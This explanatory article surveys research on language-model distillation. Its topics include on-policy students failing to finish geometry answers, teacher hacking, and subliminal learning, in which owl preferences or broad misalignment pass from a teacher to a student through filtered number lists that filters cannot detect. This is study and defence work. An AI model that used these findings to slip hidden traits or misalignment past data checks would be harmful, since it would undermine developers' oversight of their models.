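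The researchers then cut off the student's test answers after 256 tokens and had the teacher continue them, up to the usual limit. The teacher finished 34% of the answers that the on-policy student had left unfinished and 90% of those that the student had finished. The two groups come from different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. When the teacher instead took over unfinished answers where the student had run out of space, with 512 more tokens, it finished only 3%. In a similar test on training problems, telling the teacher to stop repeating itself and commit to an answer made almost no difference (19% finished, against 18% without the instruction). Giving it the correct answer lowered the figure to 7%, perhaps because it kept trying to reconcile that answer with the student's faulty working.

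On the 109 test problems that the teacher did not finish, the student's completion rate fell from 35% to 20% after on-policy distillation. On the other 391, it hardly changed, going from 73% to 75%. The problems were the same before and after, so difficulty alone does not easily explain the drop. Something about the training made the student worse specifically on problems the teacher did not finish.

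Yang and colleagues also changed the training data and the training method. All the students below used 900 geometry problems.

| Training | Right (%) | Finished (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy, correct solutions only | 48.1 | 76 |
| Off-policy, finished solutions, right or wrong | 47.3 | 74 |
| Off-policy, all solutions | 44.5 | 69 |
| On-policy, standard | 40.2 | 63 |
| On-policy, loss only on rollouts that ended | 40.4 | 64 |
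| On-policy, less random rollouts | 40.8 | 62 |
| On-policy, forward KL | 39.4 | 60 |
| On-policy, equal weight for every rollout | 40.7 | 62 |
| On-policy, starting from the off-policy student | 42.2 | 62 |

Keeping all finished solutions, right or wrong, worked nearly as well as keeping only correct ones, so the correctness filter seems to have helped mainly by removing unfinished text. That filtering doesn't fully explain off-policy distillation's lead, because training on all the teacher's solutions still beat on-policy distillation by 4.2 points. This may be because the training program added an end marker to every teacher solution, even those cut off by the length limit.

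### The gradient for the end-of-answer token

A model ends its answer by writing a special token. Because the loss covers the whole vocabulary, at every position it trains the student on whether to stop, even where the student continued writing. At a given position, let $p_v$ and $q_v$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $v$, with $v = e$ for the stop token. The student computes its probabilities from raw scores $z_v$, using $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. The reverse KL at that position is $L = \sum_v p_v \log (p_v/q_v)$.

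Raising $z_e$ increases $p_e$ at the rate $p_e(1-p_e)$ and lowers every other $p_v$ at the rate $p_v p_e$. Putting these rates into the derivative of $L$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_e} = p_e\left(\log\frac{p_e}{q_e} - L\right).$$

Training moves $z_e$ against the gradient, so stopping becomes more likely when the gradient is negative, which happens when $p_e < q_e e^{L}$. The gradient has a factor of $p_e$, so the update is small when the student rarely stops.

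Suppose the student gives stopping a probability of 0.01, the teacher gives it 0.5, and they agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. Then $L$ is 0.64 and the gradient is −0.045, a small push towards stopping. Under forward KL the gradient is $p_e - q_e$, or −0.49, about eleven times as strong. Students trained with forward KL still finished only 60% of their solutions, which suggests that the weak push was not the problem.

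If the teacher's probability of stopping is only 0.0005, the reverse KL gradient becomes +0.030, so training makes the student less likely to stop. This may have happened in the geometry experiment, because the teacher's probability of stopping was below 0.001 at every position in the students' unfinished answers. Yang and colleagues did not record the student's probability or the value of $L$ at those positions, so we don't know whether training made stopping more or less likely there.

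A low probability of stopping is also correct in the middle of a solution, before the student has given an answer, so the teacher's probability of starting the answer line is more informative. Its probability for tokens that could start that line peaked at 12% to 13% on average in unfinished answers, compared with 63% to 82% at the point where the line began in finished ones.

Yang and colleagues have no direct proof that the teacher caused the failure. A direct test would be to train a teacher to finish from the student's failed openings and see whether its students then finish too. They did not run this experiment because none of their prompts made the teacher better at recovering. They also tested only one model family, on two tasks, with one size of student.

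### Good on its own text, poor on the student's

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in text-only maths. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, they gave teachers the opening of a student's answer and measured how often the teachers reached the right result. The teacher Qwen3-4B solved 61.0% of competition problems from scratch, 28.9% after half of a student's answer, and 22.4% after 90% of it. The student's accuracy is 12.5% whatever the length of the opening, because it is always continuing its own text. The teacher's lead therefore shrank from 48.5 percentage points to 9.9.

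The decline doesn't happen in every setting. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked drop when the student's attempt was leading to a wrong answer, so mistakes probably matter more than unfamiliar wording. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that teachers stayed reliable on students' text in search tasks, where on-policy distillation worked well.

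Zhang and colleagues also came close to running the experiment missing from the geometry study. They used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to continue from students' openings, with a verifier that rewarded correct final answers, and then used it for ordinary on-policy distillation. The teacher's accuracy when continuing from half of a student's answer rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, and its student's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.3%. A control teacher given the same amount of extra training on whole problems produced a student at 32.0%. The adapted teacher taught better even though its accuracy when solving problems alone fell from 61.0% to 54.4%.

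This supports the geometry study's explanation only indirectly, because it measures accuracy in text-only maths rather than completion, and the researchers did not repeat their runs with different seeds. Developers can also withhold the teacher's signal when it fails a check, or choose a teacher closely related to the student.

If teachers get worse as the student's answer goes on, feedback on later tokens should be less useful. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that training on the first 30% of each rollout worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. Their remedy gives each token less weight as the disagreement between teacher and student accumulates. It raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average score on maths and coding tests from 55.3% to 57.1%.

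*Less is More* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports better results from stopping rollouts early, suggests another possible reason for the effect. Early tokens may set the strategy, while later ones mostly carry it out. Feedback on later tokens would then matter less, even from a perfect teacher. Neither remedy is obviously enough for geometry, because a student that gets little feedback on the end of its answers may not learn to finish them.

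### Agreement on wrong answers

*Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) shows that measuring how far the student and teacher disagree is a poor way to spot bad supervision. With a Qwen3-8B student and a Qwen3-32B teacher, 67.8% of all the tokens the student wrote were in wrong answers and had low divergence from the teacher.

That figure is large partly because most of the student's answers were wrong, and the wrong ones were longer. It is more useful to compare the shares within each outcome. In Ma's totals, divergence was low for about 92% of the tokens in wrong answers and 94% of those in right ones, so it is a very weak predictor of whether an answer will fail. Even on problems that the teacher had solved four times out of four, divergence was low for 93% of the tokens in the student's wrong answers.

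Many tokens in a wrong answer are good, especially those before the first mistake, and the teacher's agreement with them is correct. But neither the divergence nor the final result shows where the mistake is. Ma tried leaving wrong answers out of the loss and, separately, making right answers more likely relative to wrong ones. Neither method consistently reduced agreement on wrong answers.

### Evidence that the teacher's errors matter less

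Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, present the strongest challenge to the geometry study's explanation. They checked whether teachers raised the probability of right final answers and lowered that of wrong ones. A 4-billion-parameter teacher did the opposite 30.6% of the time, and a 235-billion-parameter teacher did so 50.6% of the time. The larger teacher penalised nearly all the student's final answers, right or wrong. Yet students trained only on rollouts with these misleading signals improved as much as students trained only on the remaining rollouts.

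They then removed the teacher and applied the same fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probabilities. This worked about as well as on-policy distillation on a maths competition. If the result holds more widely, much of the benefit comes from making the student even less likely to produce tokens it already gave a low probability, and the teacher's grading matters less than it seems to. That would fit a result from the chart experiment, where a 32-billion-parameter teacher did not produce a better student than the 8-billion-parameter one.

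The finding doesn't rule out inherited bias. Ding and Zhang measured misleading signals only on the final answer, which is often predictable from the working before it, so the final answer's tokens may have had little effect on training. But their experiment suggests another explanation for the geometry result. The students' answers grew to about 12,000 tokens both with the teacher and with the fixed penalty. On-policy distillation might lengthen answers whatever the teacher does, and push more of them past a tight length limit on hard problems. Training a student on Geometry3K with the fixed penalty and no teacher would help separate the two explanations.

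A study from Apple seems at first to contradict the idea that teachers are poor guides on failing answers. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) sampled many continuations from small Qwen students to estimate how often each possible next token led to a right answer. They used these estimates to calculate the ideal update at each position, then compared its direction with that of the distillation update, scoring 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For their smallest student, on a reading test, the score averaged 0.044 in wrong answers and 0.011 in right ones, so feedback was more useful when the student was failing.

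Both averages are tiny, and the scores for individual tokens varied enormously. Five of the eight teachers were also copies of the student with a worked solution in the prompt. But even taken at face value, the result is compatible with the others. A teacher can lose most of its accuracy on a failing answer and still be better than the student, as Qwen3-4B was. Armandpour and colleagues also scored only positions where the choice of next token still affected the chance of success. This excludes dead ends, where the geometry teacher did worst.

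### Teacher hacking and fresh data

A student can also get closer to its teacher while getting further from the truth. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this teacher hacking in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. To measure it, they used one language model, the oracle, to represent the truth. They trained a teacher on the oracle's answers and a student on the teacher's probabilities, and tracked the student's KL divergence from the teacher and the oracle.

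When the student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's answers for up to 50 passes, its distance from the teacher kept falling on validation data, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Ordinary overfitting would usually increase both distances. The problem did not appear within the first one to three passes, or when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every pass. For the same number of answers, the problem was worse when they covered fewer prompts. The chart students that did better with fewer passes may have had the same problem, though ordinary overfitting would also explain their results.

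Fresh data did not prevent the geometry failure. The on-policy students wrote new solutions throughout training, and they finished 62% to 64% of test problems whether they had trained on 100 problems or 2,101. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a student trained on its own answers to problems it was failing. Its divergence from the teacher fell, but so did its accuracy on other problems. This looks much like teacher hacking, even though the student's answers were fresh.

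The difference may come from the tasks. Tiapkin and colleagues used small T5 models on tasks such as summarising news articles, where a student has fewer chances to lead the teacher into a position it can't recover from. New answers keep a student from learning the quirks of one fixed sample, but a teacher that can't recover from a certain kind of mistake will give bad feedback each time the student makes it.

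## Preferences that pass through unrelated data: the number-sequence experiments

The geometry and jet students repeated their teachers' failures on the kind of task they had trained on. In subliminal learning, however, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, and in *Nature* in April 2026.

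In the best-known experiment, the teacher was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved owls. The researchers asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and a program discarded every continuation that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt, and asked it for its favourite animal in many wordings. The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher that had been given no favourite animal, showed no comparable rise.

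The researchers also tried a misaligned teacher, which earlier training had led to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. Its students began to give harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student were different models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception. They passed preferences to each other, and Cloud and colleagues report that they share the same starting weights. The researchers call the traits they tested simplistic, according to a press summary from Nature Asia.

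### Replication on open models

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in the main experiments, so later work uses open models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and got the same general result. The effect was stronger when the preference was for a politician. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

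The effect varied by animal, data type and model, though. Qwen students' preference for three of the ten animals (elephant, dog and tiger) fell after they trained on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Lists of chess moves also carried preferences, but more weakly than numbers. Gemma 3 showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none.

A model's susceptibility seems to depend on the type of data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose during training. With number lists, the rise was 9.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 for Gemma 3. With worked solutions to maths problems, it was 0.3 for Qwen and 13.3 for Gemma. Ministral has been tested only with number and chess data, so it may still be susceptible to other types.

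### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that a student with the teacher's starting weights will tend to move in the teacher's direction, whatever inputs it trains on. The proof covers a single small training step for each model.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights. The teacher takes one step that reduces some loss $\mathcal{L}$, for example one that is low when the model says it loves owls. Call the resulting change in its weights $\Delta_T$. On any input $x$, this changes the teacher's outputs by approximately $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight at $\theta_0$. The student now takes one step of its own to bring its outputs on $x$ closer to the teacher's. If it minimises the squared difference, its weights change by

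$$\Delta_S = \alpha\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive step size. Multiplying by the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The teacher's change is in a direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}$, so to a first approximation the student's step can't raise $\mathcal{L}$, and it will lower $\mathcal{L}$ if the teacher's outputs on $x$ changed at all. This holds even if $x$ has nothing to do with owls.

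Suppose a teacher and student each have two weights and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If the teacher's weights change by (3, 1), its output on the input (1, −1) rises by 2. A student trained to copy this output changes its weights in proportion to (2, −2). Its second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of (2, −2) with the teacher's change is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, which is positive, so overall the student moves towards the teacher. On the input (1, −3), the teacher's output doesn't change, so the student's weights don't change either.

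The shared start matters because both models then have the same $J$. In a student with different starting weights, the same weight may have an unrelated function, and the product can be negative. Even with a shared start, the theorem covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a large change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but can leave a smaller share of the change recoverable over many steps. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that the signal weakens when the student copies only a few outputs from a wide network.

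*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests subliminal learning over a full training run, using a small image classifier from the original paper. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no meaning. The researchers trained a teacher to recognise digits, then trained a student from the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of pure noise. Averaged over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%.

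On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This small but persistent agreement was enough for the student to learn the skill. Removing the shared component from every update reduced digit recognition to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

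### A steering vector in language models

The classifier learned from the teacher's exact outputs, but most students in the number experiments see only the numbers the teacher happened to write. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers the most complete explanation of how a preference reaches the student. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) to push its behaviour in some direction.

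Blank and colleagues ran the same prompts through a model with and without a system prompt such as "You love cats" and took the average difference in activations as the teacher's vector. They also measured the average shift in the student's activations caused by fine-tuning on the numbers. Over training, this shift became closely aligned with the teacher's vector, while the control student's shift stayed nearly unrelated to it.

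The interventions are stronger evidence than the alignment. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers left its students with almost none of the preference, even though the system prompt was still in place. Students did acquire the preference when the vector was added to the teacher without the system prompt. Undoing the student's own shift removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all.

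This account also helps explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. When a steering vector could make an untrained Qwen model favour an animal, the model's students usually came to favour it too (the correlation was 0.75 across 16 animals). Steering had no effect for four of the animals, and preferences for those four didn't transfer.

It also gives a reason for the shared-model requirement. A "cat" vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also shifts the model's choice of digits in ways that depend on the particular model. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves the shifts in the digits. A student that starts from the same model can reproduce those shifts by learning the same vector, which makes it talk about cats too. In Blank and colleagues' tests, steering the OLMo model with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher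 with the same trait had written.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nearly all the evidence from open language models comes from LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains only a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{a}{r}BA.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $a$ sets its strength. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect rises and then falls as the rank increases, and that it vanishes when training can change all the weights. The effect also depends heavily on the system prompt. The table shows the percentage of the time that Qwen students of a teacher that preferred wolves named the wolf. The untrained model did so 8.9% of the time.

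| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen's default | None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Qwen's default | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A developer could easily miss the preference by testing with the wrong prompt. The same students' preference rate can be close to 98% or below 1% depending on the prompt, so "fragile" here means sensitive to conditions rather than weak. A mismatch between training and deployment prompts is also poor protection in practice, since many developers use the same default prompt for both.

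Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning produced no preference in any of the three model families they tried, although students can still learn a steering vector that way, more weakly and less consistently. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did when they used LoRA. The choice of animals, ranks or prompts could explain this disagreement, which neither result settles.

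Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues found that language models picked up the trait only with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Another group got the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result. In the original image classifier, the optimiser made little difference.

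"LoRA artifact" is too strong as a general description, because the image classifier learned without LoRA and OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tuned the GPT models. But it fits the evidence so far on animal preferences in open language models. A company that distils by updating every weight therefore has less reason to worry about this route, though the result still matters for the many developers who use LoRA.

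### Why it takes so much data

The number experiments typically use around 10,000 lists. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, varied that amount and found that more data made the teacher's trait stronger and more specific in the student. For only 2 of the 16 animals did 1,000 examples raise the student's preference for the teacher's animal more than for any other, compared with 14 when there were 40,000 examples. A student trained on little data from a tiger-loving teacher, for instance, might lean towards lions.

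When Dong and colleagues held the amount of training fixed at 60,000 rows, students picked up the trait better if the rows contained more distinct examples and fewer repeats.

The effect also grew with dataset size when the teacher's system prompt made it "evil". Although the data was still off-topic and filtered, students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after training on 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control student. A safety check on a small pilot run could therefore pass a dataset that causes unsafe behavior at full size.

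Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, asked whether small datasets contain too little information about the trait or too much noise. They gave the teacher a known steering vector and trained the student to recover it, either from the numbers the teacher wrote or from the teacher's full probabilities at the same positions. The student recovered the vector almost perfectly from the full probabilities for a few hundred lists, but still fell well short after tens of thousands of lists when it had only the written numbers. The small datasets had enough information, but the noise from sampling one number at a time hid it.

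Their explanation starts from the fact that some parts of the vector strongly affect the teacher's numbers and others barely do. If $\lambda$ measures how strongly one part affects them and $\eta$ is the step size, the share of that part recovered after $k$ steps is about

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k.$$

When $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, the student recovers 65% of that part in ten steps. When it is 0.001, the student recovers only 1% in ten steps and needs a thousand to reach 63%. The slow parts are also the noisiest. In Chen and colleagues' model, the noise in a fully recovered part has a variance of about $1/(\lambda N)$, where $N$ is the number of tokens, so a part that barely shows in the numbers needs far more tokens. More training on the same lists doesn't help, because it amplifies the same sampling errors.

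The teacher's preference acts here as a systematic error that slightly biases its choice of numbers. Chen and colleagues' setting is easy, since the student only has to learn one vector of the right form. But their result suggests that training on the teacher's probabilities could pass on a trait with much less data than training on its text.

### Neighbouring traits

A student may end up with a preference that is similar to its teacher's but not the same. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. Training on data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, some other answer gained more probability than the one the teacher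 preferred.

The teacher's own trait came first in roughly 220 of the 900 cases. Each trait had 29 competitors, so it would have come first only about 30 times if the gains were random. In 508 cases, a closely related trait gained more than the teacher's trait itself. A developer who suspects a particular bias should probably also test for closely related ones, especially with smaller datasets.

### Misaligned teachers that only grade

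In on-policy distillation, the student writes every word and a developer can inspect what it writes, which might make it safer than training on a teacher's text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using teachers that had become broadly misaligned through narrow training on harmful answers. Each student started as a copy of its teacher from before the harmful training. The researchers trained the students on harmless prompts in one of three ways, and when they used the teacher's answers, they first filtered out misaligned text.

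The table gives the percentage of answers from Llama-3.1-8B students that were coherent but misaligned. The model's rate before distillation was 6.7%, and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

| Training method | Harmless open-ended prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy, teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Off-policy, teacher's full probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy, teacher grades the student's tokens | 67.2 | 24.5 |

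On open-ended prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more of the misalignment than training on the teacher's text did. The main cause can't be that the teacher rewarded the student's occasional openly harmful answers. When Askin and colleagues removed misaligned rollouts before each update, discarding 15% to 20% of all rollouts, the students were just as misaligned after three passes through the prompts.

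The open-ended prompts asked for things like advice, which is close to what the teachers had learned to do badly. Maths is a better test of unrelated data, and it passed on much less misalignment, even with more than six times as many examples. In one version, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the reference solutions that came with the maths problems. Neither the teacher nor the student had written these solutions, but the misalignment rate still averaged 21.8%.

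With Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues also had one misaligned teacher supply probabilities for answers written by a differently misaligned model. The student's pattern of bad behaviour followed the teacher that supplied the probabilities. When that teacher was a bad medical tutor, the student's average rate of bad behaviour was 52.8% with the tutor's own answers and 51.7% with those of a bad sports summariser. When the summariser supplied the probabilities, the rates were 12.8% and 16.4%. In this setting, clean text is no evidence of a clean training signal, because the signal also includes the probabilities the teacher assigns to every token.

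Distillation from aligned teachers on harmless prompts brought misaligned students back to nearly their original behaviour with any of the three methods. Askin and colleagues suggest that restoring alignment is easier than removing it because the models had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them.

### Value preferences and unrelated students

All the strong results so far involve a student that shares its teacher's starting weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report transfer without shared starting weights in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on American survey questions, making each copy agree more with one of two opposing demographic groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. Each of these teachers then answered 5,000 ordinary questions from WinoGrande (choosing the right word for a sentence), MMLU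 (multiple-choice exams) or GSM8K (maths word problems), and the researchers trained three smaller models on the answers. The Qwen and OLMo students are unrelated to the teachers, but Llama-3.2-3B is related because Meta made it by removing parts of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest.

The researchers then gave the students the survey questions and measured how much more often students of one set of teachers sided with the first group than students of the opposing set did. The gaps below are averages in percentage points, split by whether the teachers' training had covered the question.

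| Model | Covered questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Student: Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Student: Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Student: OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

All the student gaps are in the same direction as the teachers' gaps, but they are 2% to 13% as large. Being related to the teacher doesn't explain which student changed most, since OLMo changed more than Llama-3.2-3B on the covered questions and the same amount on the others. The student gaps are also small compared with the variation between training runs. When Liu and colleagues repeated the opinion training of larger models with different random seeds, agreement typically varied by 1 to 8 points. Averaging over many teacher pairs reduces that noise in the student figures, but probably not enough to make a 1-point gap convincing.

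A simpler explanation is that the students learned to favor certain option numbers. Both the survey training and WinoGrande use numbered options. Some teachers answered "1" to 13% of the WinoGrande questions and others to 95%, although "1" was correct for 51%. On the religion questions, the first group's usual answer had the higher number 67% of the time, so a student that had only learned to prefer higher numbers would seem to share that group's views. Reversing the order of the survey options usually reversed the apparent preferences of models given the survey training, which suggests that they had partly learned to favor certain numbers too.

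Liu and colleagues reply that preferences also passed through MMLU, where the options have letters and the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and through GSM8K, where there are no options. This is a good argument that option numbers are not the whole explanation. MMLU is not entirely neutral, though, because it includes subjects such as moral disputes and world religions, where a teacher's answers might openly reflect its views. GSM8K is the cleanest case, and retesting its students with the survey options reversed would show whether they had learned values or a preference for certain option positions.

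Even if the value result holds up, it doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives conditions under which a student must move towards its teacher but doesn't rule out such movement in other students. Dong and colleagues also found some transfer between model families, though it was noisier than transfer within a family. The most likely explanation is that a shared starting point allows strong transfer through model-specific patterns, while unrelated models can still pass on a little through patterns that any model could learn. Using an unrelated teacher is therefore a sensible precaution, but the student may still pick up some of the teacher's traits.

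### Filtering and other defences

A filter works well against a bias that shows in the text, such as the verbal habit that OpenAI traced in its models' outputs, but in number lists there is much less to detect. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a preference teacher's number lists from control lists. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random preference list above a random control list, was 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A better classifier might detect more, and a large dataset as a whole might differ measurably from clean data. But that comparison requires clean data from the same model, which a developer who receives a finished dataset usually doesn't have.

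Rewriting the data doesn't reliably help either. Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased the prompts and found that students often still picked up the trait. Freezing some of the student's layers only partly reduced the transfer, and the student learned less maths as the researchers froze more layers.

Their own remedy, liminal training, keeps the student close to its starting model early in training, when it seems to pick up traits fastest. The loss is

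$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_S),$$

where $p_0$ is the student before training and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the teacher's text. The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. Across five models, the average rise in the teacher's favourite animal fell from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2 with number lists, and from 3.3 to 0.9 with maths solutions. The students kept most of what they had learned about maths, gaining 22.2 points on average instead of 23.0, although Llama-3-8B gave up 7.3 points.

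Kitkana and Arora tried the same method on their image classifier, and it mostly failed. The student's digit recognition fell only from 55% to 49%. The penalty slowed the learning at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. In their language-model experiments, Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged the trait's probability over all of training, so a method that only delayed the trait would also score well. Their published curves for one small Qwen model stay low, which is some evidence of a lasting effect, but results from the end of training would be a fairer test.

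Reading and filtering data can't yet show that it is free of a related teacher's traits. A developer has to train a student on the full dataset, test it with the system prompt used in deployment, and compare it with a student whose teacher lacks the trait. This works only for traits someone has thought to look for. Knowing which model produced the data, and whether it shares a lineage with the student, helps the developer decide where to test most carefully. Training without a teacher's text or probabilities also needs testing, because a judge's hidden preference can reach a student through scores alone.

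## Earlier checkpoints and sibling models as teachers: GLM-5 and Thinking Machines

The number-sequence experiments showed that a teacher from the student's own lineage is the most likely to pass on a hidden trait. Several AI companies choose such teachers anyway, because training a model on one skill tends to erode the skills it learned earlier. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this erosion in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning on instruction following, then maths, then software engineering. The model's maths accuracy fell during the software stage, and it finished with only 57% of the maths improvement made by a maths-specialist model.

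A checkpoint saved before a skill eroded still has that skill. A developer can use that checkpoint as the teacher in on-policy distillation, which takes much less compute than repeating the reinforcement learning that produced the skill.

### GLM-5's final stage

The Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, in February 2026. After fine-tuning the model on written examples, the developers used reinforcement learning to train it for reasoning, then for agent tasks such as coding and web search, then for general conversation and writing. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, optimising for one objective after another can gradually degrade earlier abilities. The developers therefore added a final stage they call on-policy cross-stage distillation.

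In this stage, the final checkpoints of earlier stages act as teachers. Each prompt comes from one teacher's reinforcement learning data, and that teacher scores the tokens of the student's answer. The developers kept their GRPO training program but replaced the advantage with the usual log-ratio of on-policy distillation, $\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_S$, where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the earlier checkpoint's probability for a token and $p_S$ is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the checkpoint gives it 0.50, the advantage is ln(0.50/0.20), or +0.92. If the two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10, the advantage is −1.39.

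The teacher replaces the group average as the standard of comparison, so each prompt needs only one answer, instead of the 32 in GLM-5's reasoning stage. This let the developers raise the batch size from 32 to 1,024.

The signal contains a small error because the teacher's probabilities come from text-generation software and the student's come from training software. The two programs can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly might still receive small corrections. The team plans to move the teacher to the training software.

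The report's description of this stage gives no before-and-after scores, so it doesn't show how much the stage restored. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports results from a similar setting. A student learned five domains in turn, starting with logic and ending with instruction following. When its previous version also served as a teacher, its final average was 3.80 points higher than without this replay. Safety gained most, at 9.36 points, and the newest domain gained nothing.

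A single recovery stage at the end, which is closer to GLM-5's design, restored only part of what the student had lost. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, the student scored 46.74 after the logic stage but only 39.86 after recovery. MuSR's scoring program reads only a line that gives the answer in a particular form, and most of the measured loss came from answers without such a line. On BBH, another benchmark, the score rose from 54.14 to 63.15 when the student went on to learn maths, because the student switched to the answer format that the scorer could read. Some of the apparent forgetting is therefore a change of format, which is presumably much easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

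### Restoring a model from its earlier self

Thinking Machines published a small example in October 2025. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. It tested the model's knowledge with questions about the documents and its instruction following with IF-eval, a standard test.

| Model | Knowledge of documents (%) | Instruction following (%) |
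|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41 | 83 |

The chat data in the third row was already meant to prevent forgetting. Thinking Machines took prompts from a public dataset and had Qwen3-8B answer them, so that training on the answers would reinforce the model's existing behaviour. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved that behaviour less well. No proportion of chat data kept the original score. With LoRA fine-tuning, the model learned less from the documents and still forgot.

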